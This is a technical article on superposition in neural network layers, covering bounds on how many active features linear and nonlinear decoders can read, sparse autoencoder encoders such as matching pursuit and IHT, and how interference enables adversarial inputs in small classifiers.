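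Researchers can also recover one direction from the other. Sadeghi and Becker use the known result that multiplying a probe by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the matching storage direction. If cat and happy are uncorrelated and vary equally, this matrix is proportional to AAᵀ. Since Aᵀb_cat = (1, 0), multiplying b_cat by AAᵀ gives a_cat. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) works out another method for an idealized case, using pairs of texts that differ in only one feature. The differences between paired activations lie along the storage direction, while their sums don't vary along the probe.

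### Cosines don't measure readability

Since reading depends on the inner products between probes and representation vectors, the cosines between representation vectors can't show which features a linear decoder can read. The same problem affects a statistic that Shi and colleagues call *feature capacity*, the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself:

C_i = ‖a_i‖⁴ / Σ_j ⟨a_i, a_j⟩².

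Its sum over all features is at most d. For a million randomly chosen vectors from the Reed–Solomon code, the sum is about 2,060. Adding 3a\* to every representation vector lowers it to about 1.2, as if the million features shared little more than one dimension, but the probes from Proposition 9 still give exactly the same readings.

A better test compares each probe with the representation vectors of all the other features, then adds up the k most positive inner products and, separately, the k most negative. For an SAE, the comparison is between each encoder vector and the decoder vectors of the other features. If either sum is large in magnitude, some set of k active features would distort that probe's reading, even if all the decoder vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another.

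## Does adding a threshold, a bias or more steps to the decoder remove the cost?

A linear decoder has to return a number close to every feature's value. For a binary feature, whose value is 0 or 1, a cutoff that separates the texts that have the feature from those that don't is enough. The next layer of a network can also do more than a linear decoder, because each of its neurons adds a constant, called a *bias*, to a weighted sum of the activations and then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Garg and colleagues prove that for binary features, neither a cutoff nor a bias with such a function changes how fast the number of dimensions must grow.

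### Detecting features with a cutoff

Their Theorem 12 allows every feature i its own cutoff t_i. Suppose that for every k-sparse z with entries 0 and 1, the reading (BᵀAz)_i exceeds t_i exactly when feature i is present. Then, for k below √m, the layer needs at least on the order of

(k²/log k) · log(m/k)

dimensions, as it does for estimates within a fixed ε. Random signs come close to this, because estimates with errors below 0.5 allow a cutoff at 0.5.

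The earlier lower bound doesn't cover this case, since the readings may now be far from 0 and 1 as long as they fall on the right side of the cutoff. But nearly the same proof works. Let M = BᵀA again. When no feature is active, every reading is 0, so no cutoff can be negative. When feature i alone is active, its reading M_ii must exceed t_i, so M_ii is positive. We can therefore divide each probe and its cutoff by M_ii without changing any decision, which gives M_ii = 1 and 0 ≤ t_i < 1.

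Call an off-diagonal entry of M large if its absolute value exceeds 1/(k − 1). If a row i contains 2(k − 1) large entries, at least k − 1 of them have the same sign, and the decoder makes a mistake on some input:

- If they are positive, activate those k − 1 features and leave feature i off. The reading of feature i exceeds 1, so the decoder reports it as present.
- If they are negative, activate feature i together with those k − 1 features. Feature i contributes 1 to its own reading and the others subtract more than 1, so the reading is negative and the decoder misses the feature.

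Garg and colleagues write out only the positive case, for which 1/k is enough. In the negative case, feature i is one of the k active features, so only k − 1 others can interfere. Every row therefore has fewer than 2(k − 1) large entries, and the theorems of Alon and Turán then give the bound as before.

For a million features, this proof covers k only up to about 63, because Alon's theorem doesn't allow smaller entries in submatrices of the size it uses. The trace argument covers the whole range up to about √m and also gives explicit numbers. In row i, the k most positive off-diagonal entries add up to at most t_i, and the k − 1 most negative ones add up to less than 1 − t_i in absolute value. The squares of all these entries together come to at most 1, and no other entry is larger than 1/(k − 1) in size. Hence

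d ≥ m / (2 + m/(k − 1)²).

Raising the entries to powers again adds the factor log m/log k.

With 4,096 neurons and a million features, the formula excludes every k above 65. The limit for estimates within 0.5 of a binary value was 64, so choosing the cutoffs freely hardly raises it. The Reed–Solomon code gains more. Its inner products are never negative, so the readout is at least 1 for a present binary feature and at most 3k/64 for an absent one. A cutoff just below 1 therefore separates the two for up to 21 active features, compared with ten at a tolerance of 0.5. However, the gap at k = 21 is only 1/64, so a little noise in the activations would cause mistakes. Without noise, the largest k that allows detection in this layer is between 21 and 65.

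### Biases and activation functions

Corollary 13 extends the result to decoders of the form σ(Bᵀx + c), where c has one bias per feature and σ is a monotone function applied to each entry separately, such as ReLU. The decoder classifies feature i as present when output i is positive.

The proof compares an input that has feature i with one that doesn't. The decoder's output is positive for the first and not for the second. Since σ is monotone, the linear reading, before the decoder applies the bias and σ, must also be larger for the first. Every input with the feature therefore has a larger linear reading than every input without it, so some cutoff on that reading separates the two groups, and Theorem 12 applies. The same reasoning covers decoders that estimate binary values with an error below 0.5. In their comparison of decoder classes, Shi and colleagues give no general width for a linear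 map followed by an activation function. Corollary 13 supplies one for binary features and monotone activation functions.

The proof depends on σ being monotone. If we store every feature i (counting from 0) in the same single dimension with coefficient 2^i, the activation is a whole number whose binary digits are the feature values. Dividing it by 2^(i+1) and applying a square wave that is 0 on the first half of every unit interval and 1 on the second half gives exactly z_i, for every feature and every input, with d = 1. However, no real activation has a million binary digits of precision, and the exhaustive search that needs only 2k dimensions has the same weakness.

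### Two features on one line

The earlier example x = z₁ − z₂, with two binary features in one dimension, seems to conflict with the corollary, because the best linear decoder explains only half of the variance there and a ReLU decoder can explain nearly all of it. If each feature is present with probability p, the ReLU decoder's mean squared error per feature is p², the probability that both are present. The variance is p(1 − p), so the fraction of variance explained is

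R² = 1 − p/(1 − p),

which approaches 1 as the features become rare.

The best linear estimate of z₁ is p + x/2. Its slope is the covariance of z₁ and x, p(1 − p), divided by the variance of x, 2p(1 − p). If p = 0.01, the estimate is 0.51 when only feature 1 is present and −0.49 when only feature 2 is present.

But the linear estimate is just as good a detector. A cutoff at 0.25 on p + x/2 finds feature 1 on the same inputs as the ReLU decoder, and both miss it when feature 2 is also present. Explained variance measures the average error in the values, while Theorem 12 is about whether a cutoff separates all k-sparse inputs. The ReLU improves the values by replacing the false reading of −1/2 with 0, which also makes it possible to double the slope. It creates ties but otherwise keeps the readings in the same order.

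When at most one feature is active, the ReLU reduces the largest error from 1/2 to 0. Such gains at a particular size are consistent with the corollary, which only limits how quickly the number of dimensions grows with k. Shi and colleagues conclude from the example that a linear probe's low score doesn't show that a feature is missing from the layer.

### Correcting the first reading

A decoder can escape the k² growth if it uses its first readings to correct later ones. Take the representation vectors a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0) and a₃ = (½, 0, √3/2), and suppose that feature 1 has the value 1, feature 2 has the value 0.3 and feature 3 is absent. The activations are x = (1, 0.3, 0), and reading along the representation vectors gives 1, 0.3 and 0.5. The absent feature 3 reads higher than feature 2, because it picks up half of feature 1. (With three features in three dimensions, better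 probes would remove this interference. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, some would remain.)

*Matching pursuit* selects the feature with the largest reading and subtracts its contribution from the activations. Here it first selects feature 1 with value 1, which leaves the residual x − a₁ = (0, 0.3, 0). It then reads all the features again from the residual and gets 0, 0.3 and 0. The false reading of feature 3 is gone, so the second step selects feature 2 with value 0.3, which leaves a residual of zero.

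*Iterative hard thresholding* (IHT) adjusts all estimates together. With h as the current estimate, each pass computes

h + Aᵀ(x − Ah)

and keeps only the k largest entries. Starting from h = 0 with k = 2, it goes as follows:

| Pass | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.3, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.3, 0) | (0.75, 0.3, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0.3, 0.125) | (1, 0.3, 0) |

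The first pass selects the wrong second feature. The second pass corrects the selection and the third corrects the value.

The lower bound doesn't apply to matching pursuit, even though each step only multiplies by a matrix and makes a selection, because the probes it uses depend on the input. After it subtracts feature 1, it reads feature 3 as ⟨a₃ − ½a₁, x⟩, so it is effectively using a new probe that is perpendicular to a₁. On a text without feature 1, it would have used a different probe. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) also notes that every projection is linear in the residual, but the residual is a nonlinear function of the activations. A probe that adapts to the input only has to deal with the few active features, rather than being nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of a million others.

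For IHT, restricted isometry bounds the error after each pass. Let e = z − h be the error before a pass. Without the cutoff, the pass would leave an error of (I − AᵀA)e. On any set of 3k features, this vector is at most δ_3k times as long as e, because AᵀA is close to the identity there. The cutoff at most doubles the error on the relevant features, because it returns the closest k-sparse vector and z is also k-sparse. So each pass multiplies the length of the error by at most 2δ_3k, which is 0.4 if δ_3k is 0.2. With 16 features active at full strength, the error starts at length 4, and three passes reduce it to at most 0.26, so every feature is within 0.5 of its true value.

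Random matrices have this property once d exceeds a constant times k log(m/k). The d that IHT needs therefore grows at the same rate as for basis pursuit, and IHT also works for every k-sparse input. The constants are again pessimistic, so we can't use the proof to work out how many active features 4,096 neurons can support.

An analysis based only on coherence doesn't guarantee that repeating the steps lets the decoder handle many more active features. With k active features and coherence μ, if the strongest has size v, its first reading is at least v(1 − (k − 1)μ), while an absent feature's reading is at most kμv. Matching pursuit is therefore sure to select an active feature if (2k − 1)μ is below 1, and the same comparison applies to every later residual. For the Reed–Solomon code, this condition holds up to k = 11, compared with k = 10 for a linear decoder. But when it holds, matching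 pursuit approaches the exact values, however weak some of the active features are.

### Learning the steps

ISTA, a relative of IHT, moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount after each update and sets entries that would cross zero to zero. It minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is a version of basis pursuit that tolerates noise. Each pass multiplies x by one fixed matrix and the current estimate by another, adds the results and applies a monotone function to every entry. A neural network layer works the same way. Gregor and LeCun used this similarity in 2010 to build LISTA, a network that runs a fixed number of these passes with trained matrices.

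Training can adapt the passes to the inputs that occur in practice, so that fewer passes are enough. But the learned matrices no longer have to satisfy the conditions behind the original guarantee, so the network may fail on combinations of features unlike those in its training data. Training also doesn't help if there is only one pass, because the first pass of LISTA, starting from zero, is a matrix multiply followed by a monotone function, and Corollary 13 applies to it.

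A language model might be able to perform such corrections itself. Vompa cites a 2025 proof by Liu, Zhou, Shen and Yang that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can implement algorithms of the LISTA type. The proof concerns sparse recovery problems that the transformer receives in its prompt, so it doesn't show whether trained models use these algorithms on their own activations. Vompa calls the connection to the workings of language models speculative.

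### What a standard sparse autoencoder can detect

The encoder of a ReLU SAE consists of one matrix, a bias for each feature and a ReLU, so Corollary 13 applies to it. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained a ReLU SAE with 16,896 features on a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small. By the formula from the trace argument, no encoder of this type and size can correctly detect every combination of more than 30 binary features. Their SAE had about 36 features active on average, so it can't be right on every combination of that many features, though it may still be right on most of the combinations that occur in text.

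Many newer SAEs use a *TopK* encoder, which keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. Corollary 13 doesn't strictly apply to TopK because the cutoff depends on the input, although Vompa cites the corollary for both TopK and ReLU encoders. A variant of the trace argument shows that TopK also needs on the order of k² dimensions for binary features with exactly k active.

For two features i and j, let D_l = M_il − M_jl be how much more feature l raises the reading of i than the reading of j. Suppose k − 1 other features are active, along with either i or j. Whichever of i and j is active must read higher than the other. So any two choices of the k − 1 other features must give sums of D_l that differ by less than D_i − D_j. Nearly all of the D_l must therefore lie within (D_i − D_j)/(k − 1) of their median, while at least one of D_i and D_j is at least (D_i − D_j)/2 away from it.

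By averaging over all pairs, we can fix one feature j such that D_i is the distant one for at least half of the other features i. Make a row of D's for each of these n features, subtract the row's median and divide by the diagonal entry. The result is an n × n matrix close to the identity. Its rank is at most d + 1, since subtracting the medians adds at most one to the rank, and the trace argument gives

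d + 1 ≥ n / (5 + 4n/(k − 1)²).

As the number of features grows, the right-hand side approaches (k − 1)²/4. A cutoff that moves with the input can cancel an error that all readings share, but this helps only as much as adding one dimension. The constant is weaker than for fixed cutoffs. With 4,096 neurons and a million features, the formula rules out only k above 131.

### The gap between an encoder and a search

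O'Neill and colleagues prove a different limit. An SAE encoder is "amortised", meaning that it learns one quick rule for all inputs instead of solving a new problem for each. The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the feature values it returns and the best ones an unrestricted search could find for the same activations. Their Theorem 3.1 states that if there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active, the gap is never zero for an encoder made of a linear map and a nonlinear function. This is true even when compressed sensing could recover the values exactly. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) also describes SAEs as approximate sparse coding, with no gap only if the encoder is expressive enough and well enough trained.

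Suppose feature values can be any real numbers. If the probe for feature i has a nonzero inner product with the representation vector of feature j, then varying feature j can produce any real reading for feature i, even when feature i is absent. The activation function would have to return 0 for all of these readings, so it could never detect feature i. Each probe must therefore be perpendicular to every representation vector except its own feature's, which is impossible for all features when m exceeds d.

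The theorem doesn't apply to binary features, since the Reed–Solomon code with a suitable cutoff detects up to 21 of them without error. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the gap, so O'Neill and colleagues measured it on artificial data with known features. Their basic setting had 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its estimates and the true values. When the methods also had to learn the representation vectors, sparse coding, which solves an optimization problem for every input, scored over 10% higher than the SAE. Its advantage was larger at sizes where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible. The gap between the SAE and more complex encoders also widened with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active.

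The comparison was less clear on GPT-2, where sparse coding had a larger normalized reconstruction error than the SAE (0.070 against 0.061) but used about 19 active features instead of 36. O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimized their sparse coding method for this scale.

### One hidden layer

A two-layer decoder computes a set of hidden values from the activations, then estimates the features from those values. In the basic artificial setting, when O'Neill and colleagues trained encoders directly on the true values, one with 1,024 hidden units reached a correlation about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. On GPT-2, an encoder with 8,448 hidden units was both more accurate and sparser than the SAE, with a reconstruction error of 0.055 and about 31 active features. They also had GPT-4o describe 500 features from each method and tested how well the descriptions predicted when a feature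 is active. The median score was 0.83 for the two-layer encoder and about 0.6 for the other two methods. This counts against the worry that a more powerful encoder finds less interpretable features, although O'Neill and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. The scores don't show that the model itself uses the features.

In theory, a two-layer decoder with enough hidden units can match any of the nonlinear decoders. If every set of 2k representation vectors is linearly independent, z is a continuous function of x for k-sparse inputs with entries between −1 and 1, and two-layer networks can approximate any such function as closely as required. So 2k dimensions are enough in principle, but this argument doesn't guarantee that the number of hidden units will be reasonable. IHT gives a more practical bound for deeper decoders. Each pass needs about as many units as there are features, and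 the number of passes needed for a fixed tolerance grows only like log k. It is not clear how many hidden units a two-layer decoder would need with k log(m/k) dimensions, and Garg and colleagues name the analysis of two-layer decoders as future work.

*Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (2024) analyses the training of a network that compresses sparse random data to a string of signs and reconstructs them with one linear layer. In the limit of large sizes, gradient descent follows the same course and ends with the same average error as on data that aren't sparse. The network therefore doesn't use the sparsity that a nonlinear decoder could exploit.

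### Autoencoders that correct themselves

Two recent designs replace the single pass of an SAE encoder with repeated correction. One is MP-SAE, by Costa and colleagues, which runs matching pursuit for a set number of steps and uses the same learned vectors to read features and to reconstruct the input. After each step, the residual (the part of the input not yet reconstructed) is exactly perpendicular to the vector just selected. In their experiments, it was often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones too.

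The first test of MP-SAE used 20 artificial features in a two-level hierarchy, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs tended to align the vectors of children with those of their parents. A third type, designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but introduced spurious negative overlaps between siblings. MP-SAE recovered the structure both between and within levels, but its accuracy also fell when the true vectors within a level overlapped too much.

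On activations from four image models, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active features. Costa and colleagues also computed the *Babel function*, the largest total overlap (the sum of absolute inner products) between one feature's vector and those of r others. For a linear decoder with B = A, this is the most interference that r features at full strength can cause. Over all learned vectors, the Babel function was higher for MP-SAE than for standard SAEs, but it was lower among the features that MP-SAE selected for the same input. A linear decoder would therefore have a worse guarantee with MP-SAE's vectors, but matching pursuit can work with them because the features it uses together overlap little.

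Additional steps never increase MP-SAE's reconstruction error, whereas a TopK SAE can get worse when researchers raise the number of active features above the number it was trained with. But matching pursuit never revises its selections as a whole, and Costa and colleagues warn that it may work badly for some kinds of features. Their main experiments use image and image-text models, and their results for language are only preliminary. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports similar advantages for MP-SAE in small experiments on images of handwritten digits.

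Vompa's IHT-SAE starts from the output of a TopK encoder and refines it with passes of iterative hard thresholding. The size of each correction is learned during training. Since every pass can change all k active features, the number of passes doesn't depend on k, while matching pursuit needs at least one step per active feature.

Vompa compared the designs on CLIP, an image model, and on layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active features and three training runs each. The table gives the share of variance explained and the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces its activations:

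| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, variance explained | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 passes | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT, 8 passes | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.9989 | 0.125 |
| IHT, 16 passes | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, any kind of correction reduced the added loss by about half or more. On Qwen3-4B, four passes of IHT changed the added loss by no more than the variation between training runs, and eight or sixteen passes increased it. Matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half, using the same amount of computation as 16 passes of IHT.

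Vompa attributes this to the sizes of the feature values. In the language model, a few values are far larger than the rest, and matching pursuit subtracts those first, before they can distort the readings of weaker features. Such outliers would also explain why every method accounts for 99.9% of the variance on Qwen3-4B while the added loss varies threefold. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one layer of one language model, short training runs and a dataset of simple children's stories. The poor result doesn't contradict the proof for IHT, because the proof requires known representation vectors with restricted isometry, and an SAE has to learn its vectors and its correction steps at the same time.

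## How large is the cost on typical inputs?

Matching pursuit and related methods avoid the k² growth by correcting their first readings. A single matrix multiply can also avoid it if it only has to work on most k-sparse inputs, instead of all of them as Garg and colleagues require. The number of dimensions can then grow in proportion to k.

### Random contributions mostly cancel

Suppose the representation vectors are independent random unit vectors, with all directions equally likely, and also serve as the probes (B = A). Consider a fixed input with k active features. The error for feature i is the interference, the sum of z_j⟨a_i, a_j⟩ over the other active features. Each inner product has mean 0 and variance 1/d, because the squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all directions are equally likely. The terms are independent once a_i is fixed, so their variances add up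 to at most k/d, and the interference is typically about √(k/d).

With 4,096 neurons and 26 active features, the sum of the 26 contributions has a typical size of 0.08. If each contribution had its typical size of 1/64 and all had the same sign, the sum would have size 0.41.

An error of 0.08 is far below the tolerance of 0.5, but the decoder has a million readings to get right, and the largest of a million errors is several times the typical one. Vompa bounds the largest error in three steps:

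- For any number λ, the average of e^(λ⟨a_i, a_j⟩) is at most e^(λ²/2d), the value for a Gaussian variable with variance 1/d. With k independent terms of strength at most 1, the average of e^(λ · interference) is at most e^(λ²k/2d).
- By Markov's inequality, the interference therefore reaches ε with probability at most e^(−λε + λ²k/2d). The best choice is λ = dε/k, which gives e^(−dε²/2k). Counting negative interference too doubles this.
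- There are m features, so the probability that any reading is off by ε or more is at most 2m · e^(−dε²/2k).

To keep this probability below δ, it is enough that

d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ) / ε².

For a million features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 153 dimensions per active feature, so 4,096 neurons are enough for 26 active features. When decoding had to work on every input, random signs could guarantee only five.

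Most of the 153 dimensions are needed because all million readings must be right at once. If we use only one probe and accept a 1% chance that its reading is off by 0.5, we can replace 2m/δ with 2/δ, which allows 96 active features.

The strengths of the features also matter, because the proof uses the sum of the squared feature values, which is at most k. This sum is the same for 2,600 features at strength 0.1 as for 26 at full strength. The guarantee for every input depended on the sum of the absolute values, which is ten times as large for the 2,600 weak features. Weak background features therefore do much less harm on a typical input than in the worst case.

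No other choice of A and B makes the typical interference much smaller, at least if the active features and their signs are random. Scale the probes so that every feature reads 1 when it is active alone. By the trace inequality behind the lower bounds, the squared entries of BᵀA then add up to at least m²/d, and m of that total comes from the diagonal. Each feature is active with probability k/m, so the mean squared interference, averaged over all features, is at least about

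(k/m) · (m/d − 1) = k/d − k/m.

With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this is within half a percent of the k/d that random vectors achieve.

### What remains of the gap

On typical inputs, the dimensions needed by linear and nonlinear decoders both grow in proportion to k, apart from logarithmic factors, but the linear decoder needs more by a large constant factor. In the running case, basis pursuit recovers almost all sets of up to about 373 active features, 14 times the linear decoder's 26. Its recovery is exact, while the linear readings may be off by almost 0.5. If we lower the tolerance to 0.1, the formula for the linear decoder allows only one active feature, while basis pursuit still recovers almost all sets of up to about 373.

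Researchers in one-bit compressed sensing call the uniform guarantee the "for all" criterion and the typical-input guarantee the "for each" criterion. Mazumdar and Sangwan (2025), in *Exact Recovery of Sparse Binary Vectors from Generalized Linear Measurements*, analysed a decoder that takes the inner product of the measurements with every column and keeps the k largest. Under the "for each" criterion and without noise, it needs on the order of k log m measurements to recover a binary vector. They show that an earlier analysis of the same method implied only a bound of k² log(2m/k) measurements.

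The result holds even if the decoder gets only the sign of each measurement. A sign carries at most one bit, and identifying the active features takes about k log(m/k) bits, so no decoder in that setting can work with far fewer dimensions.

Vompa notes that the rate k log m also matches the theory of hyperdimensional computing, a brain-inspired approach that represents data by long random vectors. In the review Vompa cites, *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) store a set of symbols as the sum of their codewords. They test whether a symbol is in the set by taking the inner product of its codeword with the sum and comparing the result with a cutoff at half strength. They prove that this test never fails for sets of up to k symbols, using the same coherence argument as the uniform upper bound. This guarantee also requires about k² log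 m dimensions for random codewords, so both rates appear in hyperdimensional computing too. Vompa's version adds features of different strengths.

### What exactly is random?

In Vompa's theorem, the input is fixed and the representation vectors are random, whereas a trained network has one fixed set of vectors and many inputs.

An averaging argument shows that one fixed matrix works for at least 99% of inputs. The theorem implies that, for each input, the decoder fails with at most 1% of the possible matrices A. The failure rate over all pairs of matrix and input is then also at most 1%, so at least one matrix must fail on at most 1% of inputs.

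Most random matrices are nearly as good. With 20 active features in the running case, the failure rate averaged over random matrices is at most 0.0015%. At least 99% of them therefore fail on at most 0.15% of inputs, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.0015%.

The columns can have any weights, so the inputs can follow any distribution. Features may be strongly correlated, and some may always occur together. The only requirement is that the vectors and the inputs are chosen independently of each other.

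If the vectors are fixed from the start, the randomness has to come from the inputs. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) analyzes a cutoff decoder this way. The interference is again a sum with mean zero, and its variance is the sum of the squared inner products with the other active features. When the active set is random enough, the decoder can find it even if k is much larger than √d, the limit for proofs that use only coherence. *Two are better than one*, a 2011 paper on frame coherence, describes a related result in which a single thresholding step works for most sets of active features, whatever their nonzero values.

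Cancellation depends on the vectors, though. The Reed–Solomon code guarantees ten active features on every input, but its inner products are never negative. If the feature values are never negative either, all the contributions add up. With k active features, the readout of an absent feature then averages k/64, which reaches 0.5 at 32 active features. Giving each nonzero entry of the code a random sign removes this positive average. Two features still share at most three neurons, so the guarantee still holds.

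### From one input to all of them

A decoder that fails on 1% of inputs may be useless to someone who cares about rare ones. Suppose instead that it must work on all of N inputs, fixed before anyone draws the vectors. Each input has m readings, so there are mN readings in total, and the same argument gives

d ≥ 2k ln(2mN/δ) / ε².

Since N appears only inside the logarithm, the required number of dimensions grows slowly as N increases. For a trillion inputs (N = 10¹²), the formula gives 374 dimensions per active feature instead of 153, and 4,096 neurons are enough for ten active features.

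To cover every input, N only needs to be as large as the number of inputs whose active features are all 1 or −1, because the error is linear in the feature values and so is largest at the extremes. The table compares this number with the number of inputs that random vectors can cover with 99% confidence in the running case.

| Active features k | Inputs covered | Inputs in existence |
|---|---|---|
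| 26 | 1 | 2 × 10¹³⁷ |
| 20 | 656 | 4 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 15 | 3 million | 3 × 10⁸² |
| 10 | 9 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁵⁶ |
| 6 | 6 × 10²⁸ | 9 × 10³⁴ |
| 5 | 10³⁶ | 3 × 10²⁹ |

The third column is the limit that the finer count for random signs gave earlier. The second column exceeds it only at k = 5.

In general there are at most (2em/k)^k such inputs, so ln N is at most k ln(2em/k), or roughly k ln(m/k). Substituting this into the formula gives

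d ≈ 2k² ln(m/k) / ε²,

and the factor k² is back. The typical-input bound and the uniform bound are thus two ends of one formula, and the number of inputs that have to work decides where between them a decoder falls.

Fixing which features are active keeps the required dimension d low only if their strengths are also independent of the vectors. If someone can set the k strengths after seeing the vectors, the guarantee has to cover all 2^k sign patterns, which lowers k from 26 to 16 in the running case. A typical inner product has absolute value about 0.8/√d, so with the signs chosen to match, k of them add up to about 0.8k/√d. For large k, d must therefore grow quadratically with k again, even for a single set of features.

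### Simulations

Vompa compared the theory with simulated decoding. The main experiment used vectors of random signs in 64, 128, 256 or 512 dimensions, with 2 to 24 active features out of 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096. The tolerance ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Each combination of settings had 40,000 trials, and a trial failed if any reading was off by more than the tolerance.

The prediction came from a slightly sharper formula than the one above. This sharper formula treats the interference as exactly Gaussian, which divides the failure probability by about 2.5 · ε√(d/k). Vompa kept only settings with at least 100 failures, which limited the random error in the measured rate to about 10%. As failures became rare, the measured rate converged to the predicted one. The prediction was too high at k = 2 with equal strengths, because one large inner product then spoils the readings of both active features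 and the formula counts it twice. Vectors with Gaussian or Laplace entries, rescaled to length 1, gave similar results.

For 4,096 neurons and a million features, the Gaussian formula raises the limit from 26 active features to 31. Under the same approximation, decoding is more likely to fail than succeed once about 42 features are active, so better proofs can't raise the limit much further for random vectors.

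The experiment required at least 100 failures, so it could not measure failure rates below 0.25%. The figures for a trillion inputs therefore rest on the proof alone. The simulations used only random vectors, so they confirm the calculation but do not show whether it describes trained networks.

As Vompa describes, noise in the activations and interference share the same tolerance. Reserving a fifth of it for noise reduces the number of active features allowed in the running case from 26 to 17. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because independent noise and interference partly cancel.

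In another experiment, Vompa changed how the features are stored. The layer can store an active feature with extra strength to offset interference that would lower its reading. For each input, Vompa adjusted all the active strengths together to widen the gap between the lowest reading of an active feature and the highest reading of an absent one. This worked better than storing the true values. The decoder is still one fixed matrix, but the activations are no longer linear in the true feature values, so the representation is not strictly linear.

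### Features that help one another

Training fits the representation vectors to the data, so in a trained network the vectors and the inputs are not independent. This dependence can help the decoder.

Suppose "Christmas" and "December" always occur together, and a layer stores both in a single dimension, each with coefficient 1/√2. When both have the value 1, the activation is √2. Reading with the same coefficients gives 1 for each feature, which is correct. Half of each reading is the feature's own signal, and the other half is interference from the other feature.

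Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) call this constructive interference in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They show that it is exact when the feature values vary along at most d independent patterns. The best linear decoder then projects onto those patterns, and the interference for feature i equals (1 − ‖a_i‖²) times the feature's own value. The squared lengths of the representation vectors add up to d, whereas storing every feature at full length would take a total of m. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favors the shared arrangement.

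To test this with realistic correlations, they trained autoencoders on Wikipedia text. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words like "the". Each of the roughly 1.6 million training inputs listed which of these words occur in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The network compressed this list linearly to between a few hundred and a thousand dimensions, then reconstructed it with the same weights, a bias and a ReLU.

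The vectors for the names of the months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighboring months occur together more often. No two of the twelve vectors were perpendicular, yet a purely linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in the months' values. The vector for "Christmas" pointed towards December, so the presence of December raised the reading for "Christmas". When all the months were present, as in a list of dates, their contributions to that reading almost canceled.

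In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted the words for which a decoder explained at least half the variance. A linear decoder did this for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. The linear decoder therefore fell short for most of these words, even on average and on the kind of text the network had trained on.

Constructive interference also makes unusual inputs harder to read. In the example with one dimension, a text about Christmas in July gives a reading of 0.5 for both "Christmas" and "December". The trained networks show the same effect with the word "Beatles". The reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance on new text, but almost none when the word appeared alone. The network was inferring the word largely from the surrounding words, which improved its reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that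 contained it. With random vectors independent of the data, unusual combinations would be no harder to read than common ones.

Other toy models produced the opposite arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features sometimes merged into one, while features that rarely occur together preferred opposite directions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes small classifiers in which paired features that tended to be active together became perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference from Elhage's models to the data. If every pattern of co-occurrence carries substantial variance, dropping some patterns makes correlated features indistinguishable. The task probably matters too, since Stevinson's classifiers had to decide which of several active classes had the most evidence,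 which is hard if classes that are active together share a direction.

### Inputs chosen to cause interference

An attacker who knows the representation vectors can choose an input for which the contributions add up. In the running case with random vectors, a given feature's inner products with the million others are typically about 1/64 in size, but the few largest are four to five times that. An attacker can raise the reading of an absent feature by 0.5 with about seven features, chosen for their large inner products and given matching signs. Twenty-six features chosen without looking at the vectors almost never raise any of the million readings by that much.

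The typical-input bound for linear decoders holds only under random conditions, but the guarantee for basis pursuit covers every sufficiently sparse input, including those chosen by an attacker. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) is therefore too pessimistic about basis pursuit when it states that compressed sensing guarantees reconstruction only under random conditions, not adversarial ones.

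Stevinson and colleagues studied such attacks in networks small enough that the researchers could predict the best attack. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the most total evidence. The network compressed the evidence linearly into fewer dimensions than there were classes, then scored every class. The researchers could recompute the correct label after any change to the input, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct label.

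The small change that most raises the network's score for class t relative to class s alters each piece of evidence in proportion to the inner product of its representation vector with w_t − w_s, where w_t and w_s are the two classes' probe vectors. The attack can therefore use evidence for unrelated classes, purely because of interference. A standard gradient-based search found nearly the same changes, with a cosine to the predicted change of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded.

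Correlations in the data also affected how often attacks on one network worked on another. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their vectors differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the inputs raised this to 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. If similar data produce similar vectors, an attacker may not need to see the target network's vectors.

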